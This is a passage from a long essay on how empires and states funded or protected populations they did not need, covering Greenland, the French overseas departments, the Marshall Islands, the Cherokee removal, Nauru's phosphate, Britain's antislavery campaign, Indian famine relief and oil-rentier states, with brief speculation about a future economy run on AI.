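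France was probably now paying for influence, and Guinea's experience supports this. In a 1958 referendum, Charles de Gaulle offered the African territories a choice between self-government within a French-led community and immediate independence without French help. Only Guinea voted for independence. French officials left within weeks, taking equipment and files, and the aid stopped.

Foreign pressure sometimes directly forced imperial powers to withdraw. In 1949 the United States threatened to cut off the Netherlands' postwar aid unless it gave up Indonesia, and the Dutch gave way that year. In 1956 American financial pressure forced Britain to abandon its invasion of Egypt during the Suez crisis. Bat and Hiribarren (2014), in *Les décolonisations britannique et française de l'Afrique*, treat Suez and the Cold War as the common background to the British and French withdrawals that followed.

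Portugal was poorer than Britain or France, and the United Nations condemned it repeatedly, but it fought for thirteen years to keep Angola, Guinea-Bissau and Mozambique. The wars, which began in 1961, at times took about 40 per cent of its budget. Portugal was a dictatorship, so taxpayers and conscripts' families could not vote the government out. The wars ended only after army officers who were tired of them overthrew the regime in 1974. High costs and foreign criticism seem to have ended empires faster where the people who paid and fought for them could change the government.

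### The territories that stayed

Other places became permanently dependent on transfers. Greenland was a Danish colony until 1953 and now governs itself in most domestic matters. Four of France's oldest colonies, Guadeloupe, Martinique, French Guiana and Réunion, became departments in 1946, with the same legal status as those in mainland France. Mayotte, in the Comoro Islands off East Africa, became the fifth in 2011. The Marshall Islands, in the Pacific, are independent, but a treaty called the Compact of Free Association gives the United States military rights there. In return, the United States pays the Marshallese government and lets Marshallese people live and work in America without visas.

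These are rough figures for recent years. The French figures include Pacific territories such as New Caledonia, although about four-fifths of the people live in the five departments.

| | Greenland | French overseas territories | Marshall Islands |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 57,000 | 2.8 million | 40,000 |
| Transfer a year | 4.3 billion crowns | a little over €20 billion | $115 million |
| Per head | $12,000 | $8,500 | $2,800 |
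| Share of local income | a fifth | a third | two-fifths |
| Seats in the payer's parliament | 2 of 179 | 27 of 577 | none |

The rows measure slightly different things. Greenland's figure is the annual block grant, which its government can spend as it likes. The French figure is what the state spends in the territories, including teachers' and police officers' salaries, before subtracting the taxes it collects there. The American figure is the yearly average of a $2.3 billion package over twenty years, though about $700 million of that goes to a trust fund that will pay out gradually.

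Voting rights seem to matter. In 1996 Congress ended access to Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes, for Marshallese living in the United States, who have no vote there. It restored their access only in 2020. The United States tested 67 nuclear weapons in the Marshall Islands between 1946 and 1958. A tribunal set up under the first compact awarded more than $2 billion for damage from the tests, but the United States had given the compensation fund only $150 million, so most of the awards remain unpaid.

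Citizenship without votes offers weaker protection. Puerto Ricans are American citizens but elect no voting member of Congress. Residents of Puerto Rico cannot receive a federal benefit for poor people who are old or disabled. The Supreme Court upheld this exclusion in 2022, partly because most residents pay no federal income tax. Equal treatment can take a long time even for citizens who can vote. The French overseas departments got the mainland minimum wage only in 1996, fifty years after they became departments. In 2025 the basic welfare payment in Mayotte was still about half the mainland level.

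Algeria, too, eventually had votes in the French National Assembly. From 1958 Muslims held 46 of its 67 seats there, which was closer than before to their share of the population, about nine-tenths, but still well short of it. By then the war of independence was already four years old, and many Algerians no longer wanted to be French.

### Why small numbers make generosity easier

Suppose a country has 40 million citizens who each pay 20 in tax and receive 20 in public services. It also rules a territory of 40 million people who can pay only 2 each. Giving them the same services costs 18 more per person than they pay, so each citizen's tax has to rise from 20 to 38. If the territory has 400,000 people instead, each citizen pays an extra 0.18.

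Denmark's payments to Greenland look much like the second case. The block grant comes to about 75,000 crowns a year per Greenlander and costs each person in Denmark about 720. American payments to the Marshall Islands cost each American about 34 cents.

Population size also affects who gets a vote. In 1946 the French parliament made four colonies, with fewer than a million people between them, into departments. It gave the tens of millions in Africa far fewer seats than their numbers justified. The former prime minister Édouard Herriot warned that with full equality France would become the colony of its former colonies. He was right about the numbers, since in 1937 the empire had about 79 million people and France had about 42 million. But the people of the four small colonies had been French citizens since slavery was abolished in 1848, so the comparison does not show the effect of population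 size alone.

British policy is a cleaner test. A 1981 law gave people in Britain's remaining territories, including the 5 million in Hong Kong, a citizenship that did not let them live in Britain. Parliament made an exception for the roughly 1,800 people of the Falkland Islands after the 1982 war there. In 2002, five years after returning Hong Kong to China, Britain gave full citizenship to almost everyone in the territories it still held, at most about 200,000 people.

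Paying for a territory per person also gives a state a reason to want fewer people there. In the 1960s and 1970s, Danish doctors fitted thousands of Greenlandic women and girls with contraceptive coils, many of them without consent. Officials wanted to slow population growth, partly because of the cost of housing and schools. Denmark's prime minister, Mette Frederiksen, apologised in 2025.

### American pressure and Danish money in Greenland

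The United States has had a base in north-west Greenland since the early 1950s, and it tests missiles at Kwajalein, a ring of islands in the Marshalls. Its payments to the Marshall Islands are partly rent. It agreed to the current package in 2023, the year after China signed a security pact with the Solomon Islands, further south in the Pacific.

Denmark promised Greenland more money after the island suddenly became more contested. Around the start of his second term, President Donald Trump began saying again that he wanted the United States to control Greenland. In September 2025 Frederiksen and Greenland's prime minister, Jens-Frederik Nielsen, signed an agreement for 1.6 billion crowns ($253 million) of extra Danish money from 2026 to 2029. According to The Local's *Denmark to invest billions in Greenland infrastructure* (2025), it pays for a runway in the east and a deepwater port in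 the south, and Denmark will also cover the treatment of Greenlandic patients in its hospitals. ArcticToday's *Denmark pledges $253 million for Greenland's infrastructure, healthcare* describes such investments as a response to Trump and an effort to improve strained relations with Greenlanders. Each year, the extra money equals about 9 per cent of the block grant, or some 7,000 crowns per person.

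Nielsen stressed the island's severe health and housing problems, which existed long before Trump took an interest in it. The 2009 law on self-government had only kept the grant in line with prices and wages, so the timing suggests that American pressure led to the new money for ports, runways and health care. That pressure had a far larger effect on military spending. In 2025 Denmark also announced about 42 billion crowns for defence in the Arctic and North Atlantic, including ships, drones and surveillance, which is 26 times the new civilian money.

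Trump increased the pressure in January 2026 by threatening tariffs on Denmark and seven other European countries to force the sale of Greenland, but he dropped the threat within days. Reuters reported that American officials had discussed paying each Greenlander between $10,000 and $100,000 to join the United States. The lower sum is less than one year of the Danish grant per person, and the higher sum is about eight years of it.

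A rival's interest in a territory can therefore lead a state to offer its people more for their loyalty, at least where their consent counts. Greenlanders have a legal right to choose independence, so Denmark has to persuade them to stay. The Chagos islanders also lived on land that the American military wanted, but nobody needed their agreement. Mineral wealth could instead reduce Denmark's support for Greenland, because under the 2009 law Denmark cuts its grant by half of whatever Greenland's government earns from minerals above 75 million crowns a year.

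### From thousands to hundreds of millions

According to Cogneau's *Un empire bon marché* (2023), the countries France colonised after 1830 had about 45 million people in 1870, when France had 38 million. By 2022 they had 450 million, and France had 68 million. Supporting those 450 million people at the level of the French overseas territories would cost about €3.4 trillion a year, more than the French economy produces.

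The largest recent case of one population supporting another is German reunification. In the 1990s, transfers to about 16 million East Germans took around 4 per cent of West German output a year. West Germans complained about the extra tax, but the payments continued. But East Germans could vote from the start, and West Germans saw them as part of the same nation and expected most of them to find work. No rich country has supported foreigners on a comparable scale without expecting them to become productive.

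In all these cases the important figure is the cost relative to the payer's income, so a much richer payer could do for 450 million people what Denmark does for 57,000. But a low cost does not guarantee that anyone will pay. In the 1920s French colonial administrators proposed spending money from France on developing Africa, and the government turned them down, even though doubling the tiny sum that France spent there would have cost taxpayers almost nothing.

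## What protected people who had little bargaining power

French taxpayers could easily have paid for colonial development in the 1920s, but nobody in French Africa could make them. Some weak peoples, however, could appeal to protections such as a king's law, a treaty, a court, or voters in the strong power who took up their cause. How well these protections worked depended heavily on who had to enforce them and what they would have to give up to do so.

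### The Spanish Crown and the settlers

In 1542 Charles V, who ruled Spain and its American colonies, issued the New Laws, partly in response to lobbying by the Dominican friar Bartolomé de las Casas. They mainly targeted settlers who held encomiendas, grants that let a Spaniard take tribute and labour from particular Indian communities. *The New Laws of the Indies, 1542* (Internet Modern History Sourcebook) bans any further enslavement of Indians, even as punishment for rebellion. It orders the audiencias, the royal courts in the colonies, to free any slave whose owner cannot prove lawful title, and to appoint people, paid from fines, to argue the slaves' cases. It also requires the pearl fisheries to close if they cannot stop their divers from dying.

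Charles had practical reasons to make these promises. Officials, monasteries and hospitals had to hand over the Indians they held to the Crown immediately, and every other encomienda would pass to the Crown when its holder died. The king would then receive the tribute, and the settlers would bear nearly all the losses. He also did not want settlers to become hereditary lords overseas.

In Peru, encomienda holders revolted against the New Laws of 1542. One clause took encomiendas away from the people most to blame for the recent civil war between the conquerors, a description that could have covered almost any leading settler. The viceroy, Blasco Núñez Vela, arrived in 1544 and spent more than 80,000 pesos of royal money on an army that never fought, according to *Viceroy Blasco Núñez Vela, encomenderos and expenses for the pacification of Peru*. The judges of Lima's audiencia, who were supposed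 to enforce the laws, arrested him and put him on a ship to Spain. He escaped, raised another force and lost a battle to the rebels, who executed him. The viceroy of New Spain, now Mexico, avoided a revolt by not enforcing the disputed clauses. In 1545 the Crown gave way and let holders pass on their encomiendas for another generation, according to the encyclopedia entry *New Laws of 1542*.

Charles's next envoy, Pedro de la Gasca, defeated the rebels in 1548, partly by offering pardons and announcing that the king had withdrawn the hated clause. He then divided encomiendas among the settlers who had changed sides. The Indians who paid the tribute had no part in the bargain.

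The ban on slavery lasted better. Around 1550 royal officials freed thousands of enslaved Indians in Mexico and Guatemala. Fewer settlers depended on slaves than on encomiendas, which probably made this part of the laws easier to enforce. But while the Crown protected Indians from settlers fairly often, it protected them much less from its own policies. In 1608 it allowed the enslavement of Mapuche rebels in Chile, where a long war was going badly. And as encomiendas declined, royal officials organised forced labour of their own for the silver mines.

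### Treaties with the Cherokee

In a treaty of 1791, the United States guaranteed the Cherokee all the land they had not given up. In 1802 the federal government made an incompatible promise to Georgia, that it would buy out the remaining Indian claims in the state as soon as it could do so peaceably and on reasonable terms. The Cherokee adopted a written constitution in 1827, started a newspaper the following year and refused to sell. Prospectors then found gold on their land, and Georgia declared that its laws applied there.

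The Cherokee had many allies, including Northern churches and women's groups that petitioned Congress against removal. The House of Representatives passed the Indian Removal Act of 1830 by only 102 votes to 97. Southern states had extra seats because the Constitution counted three-fifths of their enslaved people, who could not vote. Without those seats, the bill would probably have failed.

The Cherokee also went to the Supreme Court. In 1831 it refused to hear their case against Georgia because they were not a foreign state. The following year it heard the appeal of Samuel Worcester, a missionary whom a Georgia court had sentenced to four years' hard labour for living in Cherokee country without a state licence. In *Worcester v. Georgia*, the Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee country.

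Georgia ignored the ruling. President Andrew Jackson, who had pushed for removal and won Georgia unopposed that year, wrote that the decision "fell still born". The Court had no police and went into recess before it could take any further step. By the end of the year South Carolina was refusing to collect federal tariffs, and Jackson's supporters wanted to keep Georgia from joining it. They pressed the missionaries to drop the case in return for their freedom, and Worcester left prison in January 1833.

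In December 1835 a small group of Cherokee signed away the whole territory for $5 million and land in the west. The elected chief, John Ross, sent Congress a protest with more than 15,000 signatures, but the Senate ratified the treaty with one vote to spare. In 1838 soldiers rounded up most of the remaining Cherokee, about 16,000 people, and sent them west. A common estimate is that 4,000 died.

The two promises differ in who stood to gain from breaking them. The Spanish Crown and the settlers were rivals for tribute, so the king had his own reasons to put down their revolt, though he gave up part of the law to do it. Jackson and Georgia wanted the same thing, and enforcing the treaty would have meant sending federal troops against his own voters.

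Treaties can matter long after governments have broken them. In 2020 the Supreme Court held that Congress had never abolished the reservation in what is now Oklahoma that it had promised the Creek, another nation it had forced west. State courts then applied the same reasoning to the Cherokee reservation there. These rulings mostly changed who could prosecute crimes, and in 2022 the Supreme Court gave the state some of that power back. But the rulings still strengthened the nations' position in bargaining with Oklahoma, almost two centuries after removal.

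### Nauru and its phosphate

After the First World War, the victors divided Germany's colonies and much of the Ottoman Empire among themselves as "mandates". The Covenant of the League of Nations called the welfare of the inhabitants a sacred trust. Each ruling government had to report every year to a commission in Geneva, which could ask questions but could not send inspectors or give orders. After 1945 the United Nations replaced mandates with trusteeship. Its Trusteeship Council could send missions to the territories and hear petitioners in person, and half its members governed no trust territory.

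Nauru, a Pacific island of 21 square kilometres, was a test of both systems. It was rich in phosphate, which farmers in Australia and New Zealand needed for fertiliser. Britain, Australia and New Zealand held the mandate jointly, and Australia ran the island. In 1919 the three governments set up the British Phosphate Commissioners, a body that mined the phosphate and sold it to their farmers below the world price. Nauruans received small royalties. The mined land was left covered in coral pinnacles, and nobody could farm it.

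In the early 1960s Australia offered to move the people of Nauru to Curtis Island, off Queensland. They refused because Australia would not let them govern themselves there. Australia did not force them to go, and Nauru became independent in January 1968, when there were about 3,000 Nauruans. It had already agreed to buy the phosphate business.

The islanders of Chagos, whom Britain was starting to expel at that time, were about as numerous and had no such oversight. Banaba, about 300 kilometres from Nauru, is an even closer comparison because the same commissioners mined the same mineral there, but it was part of an ordinary British colony. Japan deported its people during the Second World War, and in 1945 Britain took about 700 of them to an island in Fiji while mining resumed on Banaba. When they sued, an English judge ruled in 1976 that the Crown had owed them a moral duty but not one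 that a court could enforce. The legal difference explains what happened in court, but it may not explain everything, because Japan had already emptied Banaba, which made the removal easier.

Nauru could go to the International Court of Justice because it had become a state. In 1989 it sued Australia for the cost of restoring the land mined before July 1967, about a third of the island. According to the summary of the Court's *Case Concerning Certain Phosphate Lands in Nauru* (1992), Australia argued that the end of the trusteeship had wiped out any claim, that Nauru had waited too long, and that the Court could not judge Australia without judging Britain and New Zealand, which were not parties to the case. The Court rejected all of these arguments, the last by nine votes to four. It found that everybody involved in ending the trusteeship had known the dispute over the land was unresolved.

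The judges never decided whether Australia had broken its duties as trustee, because the two governments settled. Under the *Agreement between Australia and the Republic of Nauru* (PacLII, 1993), Australia promised A$107 million, including A$50 million in instalments over twenty years, without accepting responsibility. The sum came to about A$6 for each Australian. In return, Nauru gave up all further claims against Australia, Britain and New Zealand. Most of the mined land was never restored.

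Trusteeship helped Nauruans stay on their island and win independence, but it did little to stop the mining or secure them a fair price. It also depended on the ruling government agreeing to take part. South Africa held the mandate for South West Africa, now Namibia, refused to place it under trusteeship and extended apartheid to it. In 1966 the International Court of Justice rejected a case brought by Ethiopia and Liberia, holding that they had no legal right of their own at stake. In 1971 it advised that South Africa's presence was illegal, but South Africa stayed until 1990, after a long war. Leaving would have cost it far more than A$6 a head, since it wanted the territory's diamonds and uranium and a buffer against hostile neighbours.

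### Britain's campaign against the slave trade

Few governments have given up as much for the sake of foreigners as Britain did when it abolished slavery and the slave trade. British ships carried about half of all the captives who crossed the Atlantic between 1791 and 1805, and British colonies made 55 per cent of the world's sugar. Parliament banned the trade in 1807 and emancipated the slaves in most of its colonies from 1833. Britain also spent decades bribing, threatening and occasionally attacking other countries to make them end their slave trades.

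Kaufmann and Pape, in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, estimate that the campaign against the Atlantic slave trade cost Britain about 1.8 per cent of its national income a year from 1808 to 1867, and that Britain lost about 5,000 lives, mostly to disease.

| Cost to Britain | Share of national income, yearly average |
|---|---|
| Navy, diplomacy and courts | 0.05% |
| Compensation to slaveholders | 0.09% |
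| Lost customs revenue | 0.08% |
| Profits and trade that British firms gave up | 1.32% |
| Dearer sugar for British consumers | 0.24% |
| Total | 1.78% |

Their list also includes 0.17 per cent for lost exports to West Africa. The total leaves this out, perhaps because it overlaps with the goods that slave traders bought.

About three-quarters of the estimated cost is trade that Britain gave up. This is the most doubtful part of the estimate, because merchants who stopped carrying slaves could put their ships and money into something else. Britain paid 0.14 per cent of its income a year for patrols, diplomacy and compensation. Rich countries gave 0.23 per cent of theirs in untied development aid between 1975 and 1996. The compensation went to the slaveholders, and the people they had enslaved received nothing.

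Britons knew that the campaign against the slave trade was expensive. In 1789, 769 Sheffield cutlers petitioned against the trade even though they said they expected abolition to reduce their exports. It is puzzling that enough Britons kept paying for the campaign for sixty years.

Kaufmann and Pape think the British antislavery movement was driven by a wish to reform Britain rather than by sympathy for Africans. Most of its energy came from Dissenters, Protestants such as Methodists, Baptists and Quakers who did not belong to the Church of England. The law kept them out of universities and many public offices. They saw the planters, the aristocracy and the established Church as one corrupt system, and many believed that God would punish England for tolerating slavery. They knew little about African cultures, had little respect for them, and wanted freed people to become pious, hard-working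 Christians.

The Dissenters were a minority, so they needed a ruling party to adopt their cause. Kaufmann and Pape call such an alliance a "saintly logroll". In an ordinary logroll, two factions trade votes on each other's favourite issues. The abolitionists would not compromise on slavery and did not agree on much else, so a party that took up their cause could hope for little more than their goodwill and some moral credit. In 1807 Conservatives still found that worth having, because they wanted to look responsive to a public that had been petitioning Parliament since 1788, and abolition threatened them less than giving more people the vote.

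After the electoral reform of 1832, Dissenters made up about 21 per cent of voters. In the elections from 1835 to 1857, the two main parties were between 4 and 16 percentage points apart. A party with a 10-point lead would have lost it if a quarter of all Dissenters had switched from that party to the other. Governments therefore found it safer to go along with the Dissenters, especially as the planters had few votes left in the House of Commons, where only 12 to 19 members reliably supported the West Indian interest by 1833.

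The campaign lost when many voters stood to gain from its defeat. Britain taxed foreign sugar more heavily than sugar from its own colonies, which protected planters who no longer had slaves. A government that tried to cut the foreign duties fell in 1841, largely because abolitionists objected to importing sugar grown by slaves. But cheap sugar was popular, and Parliament equalised the duties in 1846. Brazil and Cuba grew more sugar and bought more captives, and by the late 1840s slave exports from West Africa had risen to more than 78,000 a year. British consumers were helping to pay for this trade while the navy was trying to stop it.

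However, Parliament defeated a motion in 1850 to withdraw the navy's West African squadron. That year British warships entered Brazilian harbours and burned slave ships, and Brazil finally enforced its own ban on the trade. Kaufmann and Pape credit British efforts with ending roughly 80 per cent of the slave trade.

Gwee and Tan find that ideology was the main factor behind MPs' votes to keep the antislavery patrols, according to Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025). This gives MPs' convictions a larger role than the saintly logroll does. The two explanations may be hard to separate, because voters who hated slavery elected MPs who hated it too.

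*Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* warns against treating the campaign as a model and concludes that liberals should use force sparingly. The campaign may also be a poor model for protecting people whom nobody needs, because it stopped British people from doing something profitable but did not commit them to feeding anyone. Parliament later felt no comparable pressure to provide for the freed people of Jamaica.

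### Famine relief in India

Famine victims need support almost at once, and usually have nothing to offer in return. In 1874, when crops failed in Bihar, in northern India, the British official Sir Richard Temple imported large amounts of rice and very few people died. His superiors criticised him for spending too much. During the much larger famine of 1876–78, in which at least 5 million people died, he cut the ration for men on relief works to a pound of grain a day plus a tiny sum of money.

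The scandal led to an official commission, and in the 1880s the provinces adopted Famine Codes, which required officials to watch for rising grain prices, unusual migration and an increase in petty crime. Officials then opened "test works", where anyone could earn a low wage for hard labour. If large numbers came, the government declared a famine, opened many more works and tied wages to the price of grain, so that a day's pay always bought a fixed ration. People who could not work received free food or money.

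The Famine Codes' work requirement kept costs down, since only people in need would break stones for a ration. But the same government that promised relief had to provide it, and Indians could not vote that government out. Millions died in the famines of 1896–97 and 1899–1900, when the Codes were already in force. India had no major famine for more than thirty years after 1908, and better harvests and the railways were probably part of the reason.

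The Famine Codes failed in Bengal in 1943. Food prices soared during the war, and 2 to 3 million people died. The provincial government never declared a famine because it lacked the grain for the rations that a declaration would have required. London controlled shipping and gave priority to the war. In August the Calcutta newspaper *The Statesman* published photographs of people dying in the streets, which embarrassed the British government. A new viceroy took office in October and used the army to distribute food.

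The economist Amartya Sen claimed that no substantial famine has ever struck an independent democracy with a relatively free press. He argued that rulers who face elections fear being blamed for a famine, and that newspapers keep both them and the public informed. Sen compared independent India with China, where perhaps 30 million people died in the famine of 1958–61. Local officials in China reported false harvest figures, and no newspaper or opposition party could contradict them.

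Sen also argued that preventing famine is cheap. Famines seldom affect more than a tenth of a country's people. If the poorest tenth normally receive 3 per cent of national income, the government could replace all their income for that amount, and would usually need to spend much less because people still have some food and earnings. S, the cost of keeping people alive in the earlier accounting, is therefore small and temporary, so elections only have to make rulers care a little about the people at risk.

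Critics of Sen's claim point to elected governments that let people starve. In 1988, perhaps 250,000 people died in south-western Sudan under an elected government. Most were Dinka, and militias that the government had armed against southern rebels had stolen their cattle. Voters in the capital had little reason to punish ministers for the deaths of people on the other side of a civil war. People also starved under elected governments in Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005, although Sen's defenders can reply that these crises were too small or those democracies too new to count. The claim is less informative if its defenders can exclude each awkward case in this way.

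Ireland is the most troubling case for people who depend on a richer country. When the potato crop failed in the 1840s, Ireland had a lively press and more than a hundred members in the British Parliament, which controlled the money. About a million people still died. Sen's rule does not cover Ireland, because it was not independent and few Irishmen could vote. In the summer of 1847 government soup kitchens fed about 3 million people a day, so the state could clearly reach them. Ministers then closed the kitchens and left relief to local Irish taxes. The Treasury spent about £8 million on the famine, partly as loans, compared with the £20 million it had paid the slaveholders.

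Elections have done less to prevent ordinary hunger than to prevent famine. Sen and the economist Jean Drèze calculated in 1989 that India's death rate in normal years was higher than China's, which meant more extra deaths every eight years than China's great famine had caused in total. Newspapers seldom cover the deaths of malnourished children from diarrhoea when those deaths are scattered across many villages.

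### The right to food and the 1965 massacres

Li compares India with Indonesia to explain who keeps people alive when employers have no use for them. In India, supporters of the right to food had put together what Li calls a "make live" programme. In 2001 a civil liberties group told the Supreme Court that people were starving in Rajasthan while huge government grain stocks rotted. The Court ordered every state to serve cooked lunches in government primary schools. In 2005 Parliament passed a law, later known as MGNREGA, that guaranteed every rural household 100 days of paid work a year. The government then depended on the votes of about 60 members from left-wing parties, so a committed minority held the balance of power, much as the Dissenters had in Britain.

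In Indonesia, many of the people who might have demanded such a programme had been killed. The Indonesian Communist Party had about 3 million members in 1965, and its peasant organisation had been occupying land to which the poor were entitled under a reform law. After a failed coup, which the army blamed on the party, soldiers and militias killed at least 500,000 people. Li argues that the destruction of left-wing organisations "left dispossessed populations radically exposed". When plantations took more land in later decades, villagers had few national allies.

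The comparison is persuasive about who could make demands, but less so about results. In the mid-2000s nearly half of Indian children under five were too short for their age, compared with a little over a third in Indonesia. Indonesia was richer, and its military rulers had kept the price of rice stable, partly because they feared unrest. A programme of cheap rice for poor families began there in 1998. A government can therefore feed people for its own safety as well as because they have a right to food, but people cannot sue for relief that depends on a ruler's fears.

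Households that used MGNREGA, India's work guarantee, typically got about 50 days of work, half of what the law promised. On 1 July 2026 the government replaced it with VB-G RAM G, which guarantees up to 125 days, according to The Pioneer's *VB-G RAM G Act comes into force* (2026). But the central government, which used to pay almost all the wages, has moved 40 per cent of the cost to the states, as The News Minute's *What changes as VB-G RAM G replaces MGNREGA* explains. Sangeetha G (2026), in *VB G RAM G*, reports that the states' costs will rise about fourfold, to 353 billion rupees, and that a few states will spend 5 to 24 times as much.

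Opposition politicians say that the change attacks the right to work. According to The Pioneer's *VB-G RAM G Act will burden State finances, says Congress* (2026), even some states governed by the ruling party have objected to the cost, and four others oppose the pause in work during the peak farming season. It is too early to know how many days of work people will get. But the states with the most poor people tend to have the least money, and changing who pays will give them a reason to discourage applicants, which can weaken the legal promise of work without repealing it.

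### Conditions that recur

Most of the protections that worked had backers inside the strong power whose support its politicians needed. The Dissenters are the clearest case, and India's left-wing parties played a similar role within one country. Sympathy achieved much less without this leverage. Northern churchgoers cared about the Cherokee, but few voted on that issue alone, while many Georgians stood to gain Cherokee land. Irish members of Parliament seldom had the deciding votes on famine relief.

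Protection also depended on whether the enforcer gained from breaking the promise. It was strongest where someone with separate interests could intervene, as the Spanish Crown could against its settlers. The Lima judges and Jackson stood to gain from leaving the law unenforced. Independence helped Nauru because it let the islanders bring a claim against Australia before judges whom Australia did not appoint. The Chagos islanders had no state of their own, and the 2019 advisory opinion concerned Mauritius's claim to the archipelago.

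The effect of rivalry between powers is harder to assess, because it protected some people and endangered others. The Soviet Union sat on the Trusteeship Council, and Western governments did not want to look like colonial exploiters in front of it, which gave small territories such as Nauru some protection. In Indonesia the same rivalry helped the killers, because the United States wanted the communists destroyed and its embassy gave the army lists of party members. Competition seems to help people when both sides want their loyalty and to endanger them when one side thinks they already side with the other.

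Low cost made protection easier but was seldom enough on its own. Famine relief in Ireland was affordable, as the soup kitchens showed. Restoring Nauru was also affordable, but it took a lawsuit. Britain's campaign against the slave trade is the main example of a country knowingly accepting a large cost, though even its voters chose cheap sugar in 1846.

Courts and newspapers gave weak people a way to reach these allies, but newspapers worked much faster. *The Statesman*'s photographs had an effect within weeks, though far too late for most of the dead. Nauru waited 25 years after independence for its settlement, and it could wait because Nauruans still had phosphate to sell. A family with no land or wages cannot wait a generation for a court to settle its claim.

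All these conclusions come from a biased sample. Kaufmann and Pape chose the British campaign because it was the most expensive international moral effort they could find, and they say it is the only clear case of its kind. They acknowledge that they cannot test their theory on the case that produced it. Many other countries may have had a committed minority and close elections without mounting such an effort. Kaufmann and Pape suggest studying cases in which a government considered a costly moral action and decided against it, such as the Allies' decision not to bomb Auschwitz.

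The record also favors peoples who survived as communities, with lawyers and a written history, because they went to court. Historians therefore know more about the Cherokee than about peoples whom settlers wiped out before anyone wrote down a promise to them. Some successes are also easy to forget. Few people remember the Bihar famine of 1874, because hardly anybody died in it.

A fairer test would start from a complete list of promises, both kept and broken. The roughly 370 treaties that the United States ratified with Native nations are about as close to such a list as any empire has left. Many of those treaties reserved land for the nations that signed them, and Congress later broke up many of the reservations into private plots. Native nations' landholdings fell from about 138 million acres in 1887 to 48 million in 1934.

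## States that live on oil rather than on their people

The Dissenters could push Britain to act against the slave trade because ministers needed their votes and the Treasury needed taxes from people like them. Governments that get most of their money from oil need much less from their citizens. Political scientists have argued for about fifty years over how such governments behave, and that debate is the closest thing to evidence about how a state might treat its people if machines did nearly all the work.

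### How oil income changes a government's reasons

A barrel of Saudi oil costs a few dollars to pump and sells for many times as much. Economists call the difference a rent, and a rentier state is one that gets most of its income from rents rather than from taxing its people's work. The economist Hazem Beblawi added in 1987 that only a few people in such a state produce the rent, while the majority only distribute or spend it. The governments of Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Libya and several other states in the Middle East and North Africa have at times drawn more than half of their revenue from oil.

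Suppose a school costs a government 10 and raises its citizens' incomes by 100 over the following years. A government that taxes incomes at 20 per cent gets back 20, so it gains 10. A government that lives on oil and taxes incomes at 2 per cent gets back 2, so it loses 8. Either government might also have other reasons to build the school.

In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross brought together arguments about how oil affects democracy. One is that governments with oil can tax lightly, and people who pay little tax may be less likely to demand a say in how the government spends its money. This idea comes from early modern England and France, where kings who wanted more taxes had to bargain with taxpayers' representatives. John Waterbury, another political scientist, doubted that it applied to the Middle East, where heavy taxes had provoked revolts but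 not demands for democracy.

Oil money also pays for jobs, subsidies and favours, which make opposition less attractive. A government can use the money to keep merchants and other groups dependent on the state, so that nobody outside the state has the means to challenge it. If these benefits don't prevent opposition, the same money pays for soldiers and police. In the 1990s the government of the Republic of Congo used an oil boom to build up its army and train a special presidential guard.

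Ross also describes a slower process. In most countries that grow rich, more people finish school and move into factories and offices, where their skills give them bargaining power. Oil can make a country rich without many of these changes, because pumping it takes few workers.

### Does oil keep dictators in power?

To test these ideas, Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He used the size of each country's oil exports relative to its economy to predict how democratic it would be five years later, on a scale from 0 to 10. He controlled for the country's income, its earlier score, the share of Muslims in its population and whether it belonged to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. A country as dependent on oil as Nigeria or Kuwait was in 1995 would lose about 1.5 points. Exports of metals and other minerals had a similar effect, but exports of food and other crops did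 not. That fits the theory, since farming employs many people and usually earns the state little.

Oil did more harm in poor countries. Ross's model implies that a new oilfield producing $10 billion a year would lower the score of a country of 20 million people by 0.93 points if the average income was $800, but by only 0.16 points if it was $8,000.

Ross's evidence on how oil hinders democracy is weaker. When he added taxes to the model, the estimated effect of oil fell by 17 per cent, which suggests that light taxation explains a small part of it. Government spending explained about 7 per cent and military spending about 6. The link between taxes and democracy also disappeared when he looked two or three years ahead.

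A bigger problem is that countries differ in many ways besides oil. Comparing each country only with its own past rules out explanations that stay constant over time, such as geography or colonial history. Ross reported in a footnote that when he did this, oil no longer had a statistically significant effect.

In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2011) used data going back to 1800 to examine whether countries became less democratic as their income from oil or minerals rose. Of 53 countries that relied on such resources, only eight showed that pattern. In 19, democracy and resource income rose together, and the other 26 showed no clear pattern. In a model covering 163 countries, more oil income was associated with more democracy.

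Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, used the same data to reach a different conclusion. They pointed out that most of those two centuries contain no evidence about oil. No country produced $100 worth of oil per person, in 2007 prices, until 1918, and only four did in 1949. Until the 1970s, a few Western companies took most of the profits from oil produced in poorer countries. Then governments across the developing world seized the companies' assets or forced them to accept new contracts. By one estimate, governments' share of oil profits rose from 50 per cent in the early 1960s to 98 per cent by 1974.

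Between 1940 and 1980, dictatorships with and without oil became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, those without oil did so more than twice as often. Many oil states also became somewhat more democratic in those years, but other countries changed much more. Oil states therefore look unharmed when Haber and Menaldo compare them with their own past, but Andersen and Ross argue that the comparison that matters is with other countries.

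They seem to be right about that. The size of the effect is harder to establish. If the effect began in 1980, an extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowered a country's score by about 1 point out of 100 over five years. If it began in 1984, the drop was 4.7 points. Many of the largest producers are around the Persian Gulf, so anything else that kept monarchs there in power after 1980 could look like an effect of oil. The models do allow for regional trends. In *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent tried several methods and three measures of political freedom, and found no robust long-run effect.

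The claim that has held up best is that oil makes dictatorships last longer. Ross (2013) finds robust evidence for it in a review of the research, *The Politics of the Resource Curse*. Andersen and Ross write that oil has no average effect on existing democracies. Their history also suggests that it matters who receives the money, because oil did little to protect rulers while foreign companies took most of the profits. AI income would help rulers stay in power in the same way only if the government could tax it or owned the machines.

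### Why Oman built clinics

Rulers can refuse their people a vote and still look after their health. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned a little over $8,000 a year per person from natural resources. A single autocrat had ruled each country since the 1970s, when both were desperately poor. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell from 263 to 109, and most people remained extremely poor while the president's circle kept the oil money.

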